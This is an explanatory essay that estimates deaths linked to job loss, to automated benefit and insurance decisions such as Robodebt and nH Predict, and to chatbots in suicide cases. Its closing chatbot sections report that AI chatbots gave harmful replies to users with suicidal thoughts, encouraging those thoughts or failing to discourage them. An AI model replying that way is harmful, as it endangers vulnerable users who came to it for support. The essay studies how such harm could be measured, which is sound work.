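Studies of places can't show whether the people who died were the ones who lost their jobs. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed individual workers instead, linking Pennsylvania's wage records for 1974–1991 to federal death records up to 2006. It selected men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 while his firm's workforce fell at least 30 percent below its peak. A layoff of that size has little to do with any one worker's health.

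Between 1987 and 1993, displaced men died at a rate of 5.15 per 1,000 a year and the other men at 3.67, a difference of about 1,500 deaths a year per million men. After adjusting for age and earlier earnings, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher in the first years after a layoff and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect.

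Firms might have laid off their least healthy workers first, so the researchers also compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left, and found consistent results. They dropped men who died in the year of the layoff, because a worker who dies disappears from the payroll and would look like someone who had lost his job.

Displaced men's earnings were still 15 to 20 percent lower in the long run. Given how closely pay and mortality were related among these workers, that drop could explain half to three-quarters of the lasting increase in deaths. The researchers don't claim the link is causal, since something like depression could reduce both a man's earnings and his life expectancy.

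The effect may be a different size elsewhere, because Pennsylvania was in a severe recession and these men had held stable jobs for years. Studies in Europe, where most countries have universal health insurance, gave mixed results. Swedish men whose workplaces closed died at higher rates for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no effect.

### Why deaths fell in the Great Recession

Losing a job can raise a worker's risk of dying even while the population's death rate falls. In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) compared areas of the United States that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with areas it hit less severely. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment lowered the age-adjusted death rate by 0.5 percent. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies 2.3 percent fewer deaths a year, and the reduction lasted at least ten years.

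About three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 and over, whose incomes the local downturns hardly affected. They probably benefited from cleaner air. Fine-particle pollution fell by about 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter for each point of unemployment, or 0.83 micrograms for 4.6 points. With the relative risk from the study of Türkiye, 1.08 for every 10 micrograms, the reduction in deaths would be:

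1 − 1/1.08^(0.83/10) ≈ 0.64 percent

That is a little over a quarter of the 2.3 percent. The researchers' own estimates of pollution's share range from about a fifth to all of it.

The two estimates are compatible. In the invented city of a million people with 8,000 deaths a year, suppose 500,000 people are in the labor force. A 4.6-point rise in unemployment puts 23,000 of them out of work. If they all faced the added risk of the Pennsylvania men, about 34 more of them would die each year. The recession estimate implies 184 fewer deaths in the city as a whole, so deaths among everyone else would have to fall by about 218.

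The two studies also use different comparison groups. Sullivan and von Wachter compared displaced men with other men in the same state and the same years, so a benefit that reached both groups, such as cleaner air, cancels out. Finkelstein and colleagues compared whole areas, where a few people lost a great deal and most lost little or nothing.

### Factory jobs and other jobs

Cleaner air does not explain why death rates rose across whole areas in the robot study. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) argue in *Trading Goods for Lives* that the effect depends on which jobs disappear. They studied the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed tariffs on Mexican goods from 1994. Over the next fifteen years, the death rate rose by 0.68 percent in an area with average exposure to Mexican competition. They then compared NAFTA with other causes of job loss. The last column shows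 the change in the death rate for each percentage-point fall in the share of people with a job.

| Cause of the job losses | Share of lost jobs in manufacturing | Change in death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition from China | more than 90% | +1.5% |
| NAFTA | more than 80% | +1.4% |
| Ordinary year-to-year changes | 33% | −0.35% |
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |

Even within the Great Recession, a point of employment lost in manufacturing raised the death rate by 1.4 percent, while a point lost elsewhere lowered it by 1.1 percent. If these effects simply add up, deaths rise when manufacturing accounts for more than about 44 percent of the lost jobs:

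1.1 / (1.4 + 1.1) = 0.44

Nobody knows why factory jobs are different. They may have offered better pay and security than workers could find elsewhere. Death rates also rose when groups other than prime-age men lost factory jobs, so the large number of prime-age men in factory work does not explain the difference.

About half of the additional deaths from NAFTA were among people over 65, mostly women. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that some had relied on money from children or grandchildren who were now out of work. The robot study covers only people of working age, so it would miss deaths like these.

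The mix of jobs lost also makes it hard to estimate how many deaths robots caused nationwide. A loss of 400,000 to 750,000 jobs is roughly 0.17 to 0.33 percent of the 230 million Americans aged 16 and over in 2007. If all those jobs had been in manufacturing, the 1.4 percent effect would imply about 6,000 to 11,000 extra deaths a year at all ages. If half had been in services, the same method would give only about 600 to 1,200. The evidence that robots raised deaths in the places that adopted them is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any national total.

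### What comparing places can miss

People move away when jobs disappear, and this can distort death rates in either direction. Suppose an area has 100,000 people and 400 deaths a year, and 5,000 healthy residents leave, of whom 5 would have died that year. The remaining 95,000 have 395 deaths, so the death rate rises by 4 percent although nobody's risk has changed. If the official population figures miss the departures, the rate appears to fall because some deaths now happen elsewhere.

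Both recent area studies checked whether migration affected their results. In the recession study, Finkelstein and colleagues grouped older people by where they lived in 2003, which reduced the estimated fall in mortality from 0.51 to 0.37 percent for each percentage point rise in unemployment. In the trade study, they found no sign that areas exposed to NAFTA lost population overall. Neither check covers working-age people in the areas with the most robots.

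Opioids are a more serious difficulty because prescriptions rose steeply during the years of the robot study, and overdoses would have risen in many factory towns even without robots. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study in which a 1 percent rise in a county's unemployment rate was associated with a 4.6 percent rise in overdose deaths. But during the Great Recession, drug-poisoning deaths fell where unemployment rose most, so unemployment alone is a poor predictor of overdoses.

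The robot project's findings on opioid supply also conflict. The working paper reported that robots raised mortality more in states with fewer opioid prescriptions. O'Brien's later summary reports a larger effect on overdose deaths in places with more prescriptions. The later result makes more sense if people who lose their jobs are more likely to die when opioids are easy to get. In that case, lost work and opioids jointly caused some of the deaths, and attributing those deaths in full to each cause would count them twice. Opioids can't easily explain the rise in homicide or heart disease, and the NAFTA estimate held up when the researchers controlled for the opioid epidemic.

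Robots in one place can also affect deaths elsewhere, which biases comparisons between areas. Suppose robots raise deaths by 30 per 100,000 in the zones that adopt them and by 10 in other zones, whose factories lose customers as a result. Comparing the two gives an increase of 20, which is too low for the adopting zones and leaves out the deaths in the others. Now suppose the only spillover is cheaper goods, which prevent 10 deaths per 100,000 everywhere, reducing the net increase in the adopting zones from 30 to 20. The comparison then gives 30, which is too high. Neither error shows up in the data, because a comparison between areas can't detect an effect that all areas share. The estimate of 2,400 overdose deaths has this weakness because it scales up local differences to the whole country.

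### White-collar workers whom nobody hired

AI can do office work, so it could affect a different part of the workforce. Employers might respond by hiring fewer people without laying anyone off. Suppose this left the United States with 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would otherwise have had.

Layoff studies can't detect the loss when a graduate never gets a first office job, because the graduate has no employer to leave, no date of loss and no earlier wage for comparison. The Pennsylvania men, for example, were in the study because they had held a job for six years. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, used a design that could be adapted to AI. They classified all Norwegian employees aged 33 to 52 in 2003 by how routine their occupation was and examined their employment and health about fifteen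 years later. But this design also starts with people who already have jobs.

The most relevant evidence is Schwandt and von Wachter's finding, cited by Finkelstein and colleagues, that Americans who entered the labor market during a recession, at ages 16 to 22, had higher death rates in the long run. This may not fully apply to AI, since a recession makes most kinds of work harder to find, whereas AI might reduce hiring mainly in offices.

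A rough calculation suggests that few of these deaths would appear soon. If the 1.5 million people in this example were mostly in their twenties, when about 1 person in 1,000 dies each year, about 1,500 would die each year anyway. The long-run increase of 10 to 15 percent from Pennsylvania would add 150 to 225 deaths a year. The early increase of 50 to 100 percent would add 750 to 1,500, but missing out on a job is probably less of a shock than losing one after six years. The same percentage increase would cause many more deaths once this group reached middle age.

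The area studies don't show whether deaths would rise or fall. If none of the 1.5 million found other jobs, the share of Americans with a job would fall by about 0.55 percentage points. The effect for non-manufacturing jobs would then imply about 19,000 fewer deaths a year, and the effect for manufacturing jobs about 24,000 more. The first figure is probably wrong for AI, because deaths fell in the Great Recession largely due to reduced economic activity. If companies produce as much as before with fewer office workers, most factories, trucks and power stations will keep running, and data centers will add to electricity demand. The second figure comes from factory towns dominated by a few employers, and white-collar workers may have better alternatives.

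Researchers could repeat the robot design for AI by giving each area an exposure score based on its mix of occupations. The comparison would be weaker, because AI tools reach every region at about the same time and companies can hire remote staff anywhere. Following people by year of birth and education would avoid some of these problems and include those who never found a first job. Researchers would need linked employment and death records for decades, since someone who is 22 in 2026 will not turn 45 until 2049. Overdoses and suicides might give an earlier signal, because they account for a much larger share of deaths among young adults than among older people.

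## Automated decisions on benefits and medical care: linking decisions to death records

Welfare agencies and insurers record the name of each person whose payment they refuse and the date, so researchers could match individual refusals to death records. They couldn't do this for jobs that employers never create, because nobody can identify the people who missed out. Nobody appears to have published a study matching death records to either of the two most criticized kinds of automated decision, Australia's Robodebt debt notices and US health insurers' refusals of care.

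### Robodebt and the 2,030 deaths

Robodebt looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing people's reported income with their tax records. It ran from a pilot in 2015 until May 2020 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. When the two differed, the system sent a letter giving the person 28 days to confirm or correct the figures. If the person could not supply old payslips, the system spread the year's income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December and claimed unemployment benefits from January to June would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and could be billed for money they did not owe.

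Centrelink sent about 20,000 letters a year before automation and about 20,000 a week in the early days of Robodebt, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Centrelink’s Flawed Robo-Debt System is Killing Our Most Vulnerable*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The New Daily's *robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million in June 2026.

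*No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* (McCutchan, 2023) traces that widespread online claim to the government's answer to a senator's question. The government sent 925,000 initial Robodebt letters between July 2016 and October 2018, and 2,030 recipients had died by the end of that period. Only 812 of them had gone on to receive a debt notice. The welfare agency had classed 663 of the 2,030 as vulnerable, a category that includes mental illness and homelessness, but it did not record why anyone had died.

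The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. It also knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter sent in 2017. According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". It gave no total and doubted that anyone could reliably compile one.

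Some of the letter recipients would have died in those 28 months anyway. If the agency sent the letters at an even pace, the average recipient had 14 months of follow-up:

925,000 × 14/12 ≈ 1.08 million person-years

The agency did not publish a full age breakdown, so the age shares in the next table are guesses. They describe a fairly young group because most people on unemployment and student payments who also had paid work were probably young. The death rates are approximate and cover all Australians of each age.

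| Age | Assumed share of recipients | Deaths per 1,000 per year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50% | 0.5 | 270 |
| 35–44 | 20% | 1.1 | 240 |
| 45–54 | 18% | 2.4 | 470 |
| 55–64 | 12% | 5.3 | 690 |
| All | 100% | | about 1,660 |

The 2,030 recorded deaths are about 22 percent more than would be expected at national death rates. But people on benefits are poorer and sicker than other Australians of the same age. If their death rates were 1.5 times the national ones, about 2,500 of them would have died even if no letters had been sent. The count is therefore compatible both with no effect and with several hundred deaths caused by the scheme.

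Younger recipients may have died at a higher rate than this table predicts. The only available age figure, 429 deaths under 35, comes from Nature Trail's *Centrelink’s Robodebt computer scam (2016-2018) intimidated 2030 vulnerable Australians to suicide*, a blog post whose headline is false. Those deaths were 1.6 times the expected number, compared with about 1.15 times for older recipients. The difference could be a sign of harm, or more than half of the recipients may have been under 35.

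The Department of Human Services defended the scheme with a bad comparison, saying that the death rate among letter recipients was less than a tenth of the 3.64 percent among all its customers. Those customers include old-age pensioners, who die at far higher rates than people looking for work. The department also said that 222 days had passed between letter and death, apparently on average, and that many other things could have happened in that time. But the gap depends mostly on when the letters went out. If they went out evenly over 28 months and had no effect on deaths, the average gap would be about 284 days. A shorter gap could mean that deaths clustered soon after the letters or that more letters went out late in the period.

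### Suicides and the missing comparison group

Suicides are easier to estimate than deaths from all causes, but still hard to separate from the baseline. Jane Pirkis, a suicide researcher at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides in the same period, and thought it unlikely that Robodebt had caused a third of them. The 6,500 suicides amount to about 14 a year per 100,000 people aged 15 and over. At that rate, about 150 letter recipients would have died by suicide even without the scheme.

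*Financial indebtedness and suicide* (Rojas, 2021) used official records to follow 180,842 Swedes aged 18 to 64 for a year after the state enforcement authority registered a debt against them, and compared them with 928,265 people from the general population. The odds of suicide were 2.5 times as high among the debtors. If Robodebt letters had raised the risk that much for everyone who got one, they would have caused about 225 suicides, or a ninth of the 2,030 deaths. The true effect could be smaller, because illness and job loss cause both debt and suicide, and most people who received a letter did not get a debt notice in the same period. It could be larger if welfare recipients were already at much higher risk than other Australians.

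An extra 225 deaths would be very hard to detect in a total of 2,030. Chance alone would move that total by about 90 in either direction, and a 10 percent error in the expected number of deaths would change the excess by about as much as the suicides would.

Letter recipients were probably healthier than other people on the same benefits, because someone with a mismatch in their tax records must have had a job at some point. A better comparison group than people who got no letter would be people with the same kind of mismatch whose letters went out later. Researchers could compare deaths among people who received letters in early 2017 with deaths over the same months among people who were due to receive theirs in 2018. They would have to define both groups by the date the system found the mismatch. A list of letters sent in 2018 would leave out anyone who died in 2017, so the later group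 would appear to have had no deaths before its letters arrived.

Australian researchers have already linked much of the data needed for such a study. *Using Data Integration to Improve Health and Welfare Insights* describes how the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare linked the 2011 census to death registrations, and added tax and benefit data, to study who dies by suicide. A Robodebt study would also need the welfare agency's records of who was sent a letter and when.

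### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

In the United States, the most prominent dispute is over how long insurers pay for rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut that care short. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, government-funded alternatives to traditional Medicare. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to predict how many days of care the patient will need. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

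The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. If researchers only matched refusals with death records, they would count his death as one that followed a refusal, without knowing that he had kept receiving care.

The 90 percent error rate that news reports and social media posts often give for the program comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 refusals could nearly all have been correct or nearly all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 percent too high for refusals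 in general, but the sickest patients may be least able to appeal.

Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that in 2023 the program's insurers decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before treating a patient. They refused 3.2 million, patients appealed about 12 percent of those refusals, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. These figures cover all reviews, whether or not they used software.

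UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only helps plan patients' care and that doctors decide on coverage under Medicare's rules. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them continue to sue for breach of contract. According to Potter, the families have since forced the company to turn over internal information. As of late September 2026, no court had decided whether the program caused wrongful refusals. Humana, which used the same program, and Cigna, which used a different system, face similar suits.

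### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. Since January 1, 2026, a pilot program called WISeR has required it for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that the companies' pay depends on how many requests do not end in a paid claim.

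The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the program, also wrote to four of the six companies between January and March with complaints about backlogs, missing paperwork and refusal patterns it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records describe widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, quotes doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". These accounts are good evidence that the pilot delayed care, but they do not give the number of patients who became sicker or died as a result.

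*Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June. In July the Senate voted along party lines to keep the pilot running.

CMS has a serious case for the program. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, and in a critical assessment, *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) accepts that this can encourage them to order care that patients do not need. Refusing such care can prevent deaths, since every operation carries some risk. One procedure in the pilot, keyhole surgery for arthritis of the knee, did no better than sham surgery in clinical trials. CMS left emergency care out of the pilot, along with services for which a long delay would be dangerous. A clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

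Review by a clinician adds little protection when the clinician has only a few seconds for each case, or when the employer sets a target based on the software's prediction. The lawsuit against Cigna alleges that the company's doctors refused claims in batches at about one a second. The payment rule punishes a company only when a patient appeals, and most patients in private plans do not.

### Two studies of insurance and death

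Economists have solved a similar problem for health insurance. Uninsured people are poorer and often sicker than insured people, so simply comparing their death rates would mix the effect of insurance with the effects of poverty and illness.

The US Internal Revenue Service planned to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a tax penalty for going without health insurance and tell them how to get covered. It could afford only 3.9 million letters, so it left out about 600,000 households at random. *Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) used tax and death records to compare the two groups. Among people aged 45 to 64 who had lacked coverage, there was one fewer death over the next two years for every 1,648 people sent a letter, or about 700 fewer deaths in all. The paper found no such effect among younger people.

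Chance decided who got a letter, so the two groups should have been alike in every other way, and the drop in deaths is strong evidence that coverage prevents deaths. The size of the effect is doubtful, though. The letters raised coverage by only a percentage point or two, while deaths fell by 0.06 percentage points. If the letters worked only through coverage, they prevented 3 to 6 deaths for every 100 people who gained it, but normally only about 1 in 100 people of that age die in two years. The people who responded may have been unusually sick, or the true effect may be near the low end of the margin of error.

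Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021), in *Medicaid and Mortality*, compared states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 with states that did not. They linked responses from a large census survey taken before the expansion to federal death records, and looked at people aged 55 to 64 with low incomes or little schooling. Death rates in the two groups of states moved in parallel until 2014. Afterwards, the yearly rate in the expansion states fell by 132 deaths per 100,000 people relative to the other states, a reduction of 9.4 percent. There was no similar change among people over 65, who already had Medicare. The expansion states could still have differed in other ways that affected death rates, which is less of a concern with the random letters.

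Both designs could work for refusals of care. Medicare could offer extra help with appeals to a randomly chosen half of the patients whose requests it refuses, then compare deaths in the two halves, including patients who ignored the offer. The difference would measure the harm from refusals that an appeal would have reversed. Budget limits could justify choosing patients at random, as they did for the tax letters.

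Researchers could study the pilot by comparing its six states with others before and after January 2026. They should select patients by their 2025 diagnoses rather than by whether a doctor requested a procedure, because some doctors will stop requesting them. Medicare's claims and death dates would make this study feasible now, but many of the procedures relieve pain or improve movement and probably have little effect on survival. Delayed treatment of chronic wounds is more likely to cause deaths, because the wounds can become infected.

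### A hypothetical path from refusals to deaths

The next table follows 100,000 invented refusals through to deaths within a year. It describes no real insurer.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 10% of patients appeal and 80% of them win | 92,000 refusals stand |
| Care from elsewhere | 30% pay themselves or find another treatment | 64,400 patients go without |
| Usefulness | 25% of the missed care would have helped | 16,100 patients lose useful care |
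| Harm | Their yearly risk of death rises from 8% to 8.8% | 129 more deaths |
| Complications avoided | 1 in 1,000 of the other 48,300 would have died of the treatment | 48 fewer deaths |
| Net toll | | about 81 deaths |

The appeal figures are close to those for Medicare Advantage. The assumed 10 percent rise in risk is close to the 9.4 percent in the Medicaid study, but that study measured the effect of access to insurance in a group where many people's coverage did not change. Losing one treatment could raise risk by much less, or by much more if the treatment was essential. The other assumptions are guesses. The table leaves out delays before an approval, deaths after the first year, and patients whose doctors never requested approval.

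The result is most sensitive to how much losing useful care raises the risk of death. If the risk rose by only 2 percent, to 8.16 percent a year, the loss of care would cause 26 deaths and the refusals would save 22 lives on balance. The refusals would cause as many deaths as they prevented if the risk rose by a little under 4 percent.

The net toll of 81 cannot all be attributed to the software, since human reviewers also refuse care. If they would have issued half of these refusals without it, and those refusals had the same average effect on deaths as the rest, the software would account for about 40 deaths. An insurer could estimate how many refusals staff would issue without the software by having them decide a random sample of cases without seeing its recommendation.

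About 8,000 of the 100,000 patients would die within a year anyway. That is as many as in the invented city of a million, where an excess of about 80 deaths was too small to notice. Even if researchers knew the baseline exactly, they would need nearly five times as many refusals to tell such an effect from chance. Medicare Advantage insurers issue more than enough refusals in a year.

### Who holds the records

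Several organizations hold the records that a study would need, and none of them has the full set.

| Record | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, date and software output | Services Australia, the welfare agency | Insurers, or the review companies in the pilot |
| Date of death | State and territory registries | Social Security and Medicare files |
| Cause of death | Registries and the national statistics bureau | State death certificates, compiled in the National Death Index |
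| Care the patient received | Medicare and hospital records | Insurance claims |

Claims data alone are not enough in the United States, because care that a patient never receives produces no bill. Researchers would need the refused requests, with an identifier they could match to Medicare's files. They would also need the program's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision and the outcome of any appeal. CMS can require most of this from the companies it pays. Insurers have little reason to volunteer it while families are suing them, and documents that a court forces them to disclose often remain confidential.

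In Australia, the government could order the linkage. *Categorised mortality rate for government payment recipients* (Lakes) reports that in 2024 the Department of Social Services offered to release yearly counts of the payments it had cancelled because of a death, by payment type, from 2003 to 2023. Those totals could reveal a large rise in deaths among people on unemployment benefits during Robodebt. They would miss anyone who had left benefits before dying, and many Robodebt letters concerned payments from years earlier.

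In 2025 a senator asked how often Services Australia's systems had flagged a possible link between a refusal, cancellation or debt decision and a death or suicide. The agency answered "Nil" because its computer system does not collect customers' cause of death (*Question on notice no. 4*, 2025). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. If such a body could also match decisions with death registrations, it could routinely check for harm.

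Linkage is less useful when a fault affects few people. The Saturday Paper reports that ten welfare recipients died after a computer fault wrongly cut off their payments. Officials noticed the fault in April 2020 but did nothing about it for more than three years. Ten deaths are too few for a comparison of death rates to show much, so a coroner, or another investigator with access to each person's file, would have to find out whether the lost income contributed.

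## Chatbots and suicide: case reports against expected deaths

Families have linked few enough suicides to chatbots that each can be investigated individually, as with the ten welfare recipients in Australia. In March 2023, a Belgian widow alleged that her husband, who was in his thirties, had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old American sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits mostly allege negligence, wrongful death and a defective product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter law on products.

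Not all 33 suits concern American deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three of the suits in October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, and the announcement describes other claims as mental health harms. Counts of news articles would also overstate the number of deaths. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found 71 articles about people whose mental health worsened around the time they used a chatbot, but the articles described only 36 different people. The review also covers psychosis and self-harm as well as suicide.

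A court may find that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, since lawyers can read the conversations. But the number of suits is a poor measure of how many such deaths there have been, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, suspects that they contributed to the death and gets a lawyer.

### What 0.15 percent measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that is roughly 1.3 million people a week. If 18 percent of them are in the United States, that is about 230,000 people.

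The estimate comes from software that flags conversations, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change it a lot. If 0.1 percent of users really showed such signs, and the software caught nine-tenths of them but also flagged 0.06 percent of everyone else, it would flag 0.15 percent of users. Two in five of those flags would be false alarms. The software also misses some people who are in danger.

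Even a perfectly accurate figure would show only the state people were in when they wrote to ChatGPT, not whether the replies made them better or worse.

### From conversations to harmful replies

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often the replies were bad. They first defined the question: each year, in how many conversations where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm do AI systems encourage those thoughts or acts, or fail to discourage them? This specifies the population at risk, the exposure, the harmful event and the period.

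They then searched two incident databases built from news reports, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor.

| Database | Year | Matching entries | Individual cases after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 12 | 6 |
| OECD monitor | 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| OECD monitor | 2025 | 77 | 3 |

Most of the OECD monitor's entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots. In the AI Incident Database, half of the 2025 entries were safety tests or summaries of many cases. One summary was based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. The software Mengesha and colleagues used to read the entries estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in 2025, mainly because of two of the summaries.

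The researchers could not answer the question from a handful of cases, so they built an estimate from other figures. They estimated that 34 million Americans used any chatbot each week in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of these people had a relevant conversation each week, and multiplied by the share of replies that were harmful, which they set at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

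| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful replies per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.56 |

The last ratio, the change in harm per exposure, is 1.7/3, or about 0.56 from the unrounded figures. The paper inverts the fraction and prints 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. Its conclusion still follows from its figures. Each conversation became about 44 percent less likely to get a harmful reply, while the number of harmful replies grew.

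The yearly totals don't show how the number of harmful replies changed during 2025. If the number of users grew steadily through the year, the same assumptions give about 1 million harmful replies in the first three months and about 350,000 in the last three. On these assumptions, roughly four-fifths of the year's harmful replies came before August.

### What rests on company data

The researchers applied the 0.15 percent to every month and every company, so it affects both totals but not the ratio between them. The fall in harm per conversation therefore depends on the shares of harmful replies, which come from OpenAI's tests.

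OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless applied them to all relevant conversations. If the true error rate before August 2025 was 6 percent instead of 60, the estimate for 2024 would be 240,000 harmful replies instead of 2.4 million.

The trend is more reliable than the totals, but its size is also in doubt. The drop from 60 to 8 percent is a reduction of 87 percent, but clinicians who compared replies from the October 2025 model with those from GPT-4o, an older model, found only 52 percent fewer undesirable ones. If harmful replies had fallen by 52 percent in August 2025 and stayed at that level, the 2025 total would be about 5.2 million and harm per conversation would have fallen by about 29 percent. Clinicians also disagreed about whether a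 reply was acceptable in roughly a quarter of cases.

Users of other chatbots may have had different experiences. OpenAI's share of US chatbot use fell from about 80 to 60 percent over the two years, and Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. Most of the prominent cases involve teenagers, and companion chatbots, which play a character, are popular with that age group.

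Surveys can measure harmful replies without relying on chatbot companies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 13 percent reported that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is good evidence that such replies have not been rare, although it depends on how the teenagers interpreted what the chatbot wrote.

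### A harmful reply is not a death

Nobody knows how often a harmful reply leads to a death, but it must be very rare. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,789 suicides in the United States in 2025. Even if harmful replies had caused them all, that would be one death per 80 or so of the estimated 4 million replies.

The "4 million" isn't a count of distinct people either, because the method counts a person again in every week they have such a conversation. The 12 million conversations in 2025 could come from as few as 240,000 people who wrote every week, or from many millions who wrote once.

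Many of the people in these conversations would be at high risk whatever the chatbot replied. Suppose the 230,000 Americans who show explicit signs in a given week die by suicide at 20 times the ordinary rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year. The figure of 20 is invented, but some large multiple is likely. Then about 660 people a year would die while in that state even if every reply were perfect, and families could find a troubling conversation on many of their phones.

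### Twenty-four thousand expected deaths

Chatbot use is now so common that many people who die by suicide will have used one. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 51 percent of American adults do not use chatbots, so about 49 percent do. If users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the number expected each year is:

48,789 × 0.49 ≈ 23,900

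That is about 65 deaths a day even if chatbots have no effect. This figure depends on who counts as a user. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65 percent of adults had used a language model in the past week, a higher share than Pew found for any use three months earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that one in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support.

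| Who counts as a user | Share of adults | Expected suicides a year |
|---|---|---|
| Used a language model in the past week | 65% | 31,700 |
| Uses chatbots at all | 49% | 23,900 |
| Uses chatbots daily | 24% | 11,700 |
| Uses chatbots for emotional support | 10% | 4,900 |

Users are younger than other adults, but this has little effect on the figures, because KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports similar suicide rates across adult age groups. The figure in the last row is very probably too low, since people who look for emotional support are more likely to be in distress.

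Prior chatbot use therefore doesn't show, in the aggregate, that chatbots cause suicides. About 32 daily users would be expected to die by suicide each day, nearly all of them within a day or so of using a chatbot. Finding ChatGPT on the phones of half the people who died by suicide would be expected by chance. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that chatbots cause few deaths, though, because a few dozen cases could be all of the deaths they caused or a tiny fraction of them.

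### Too small for the yearly totals

If chatbots raised every user's risk of suicide by 1 percent, they would cause about 240 deaths a year in the United States. Chance alone moves a yearly total of 48,800 suicides by about 430 in either direction. The real variation is larger because the suicide rate also changes. It rose 37 percent between 2000 and 2018, fell 5 percent by 2020, and in 2022 reached its highest level since 1941, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Suicide rate falls slightly in 2024* (2025).

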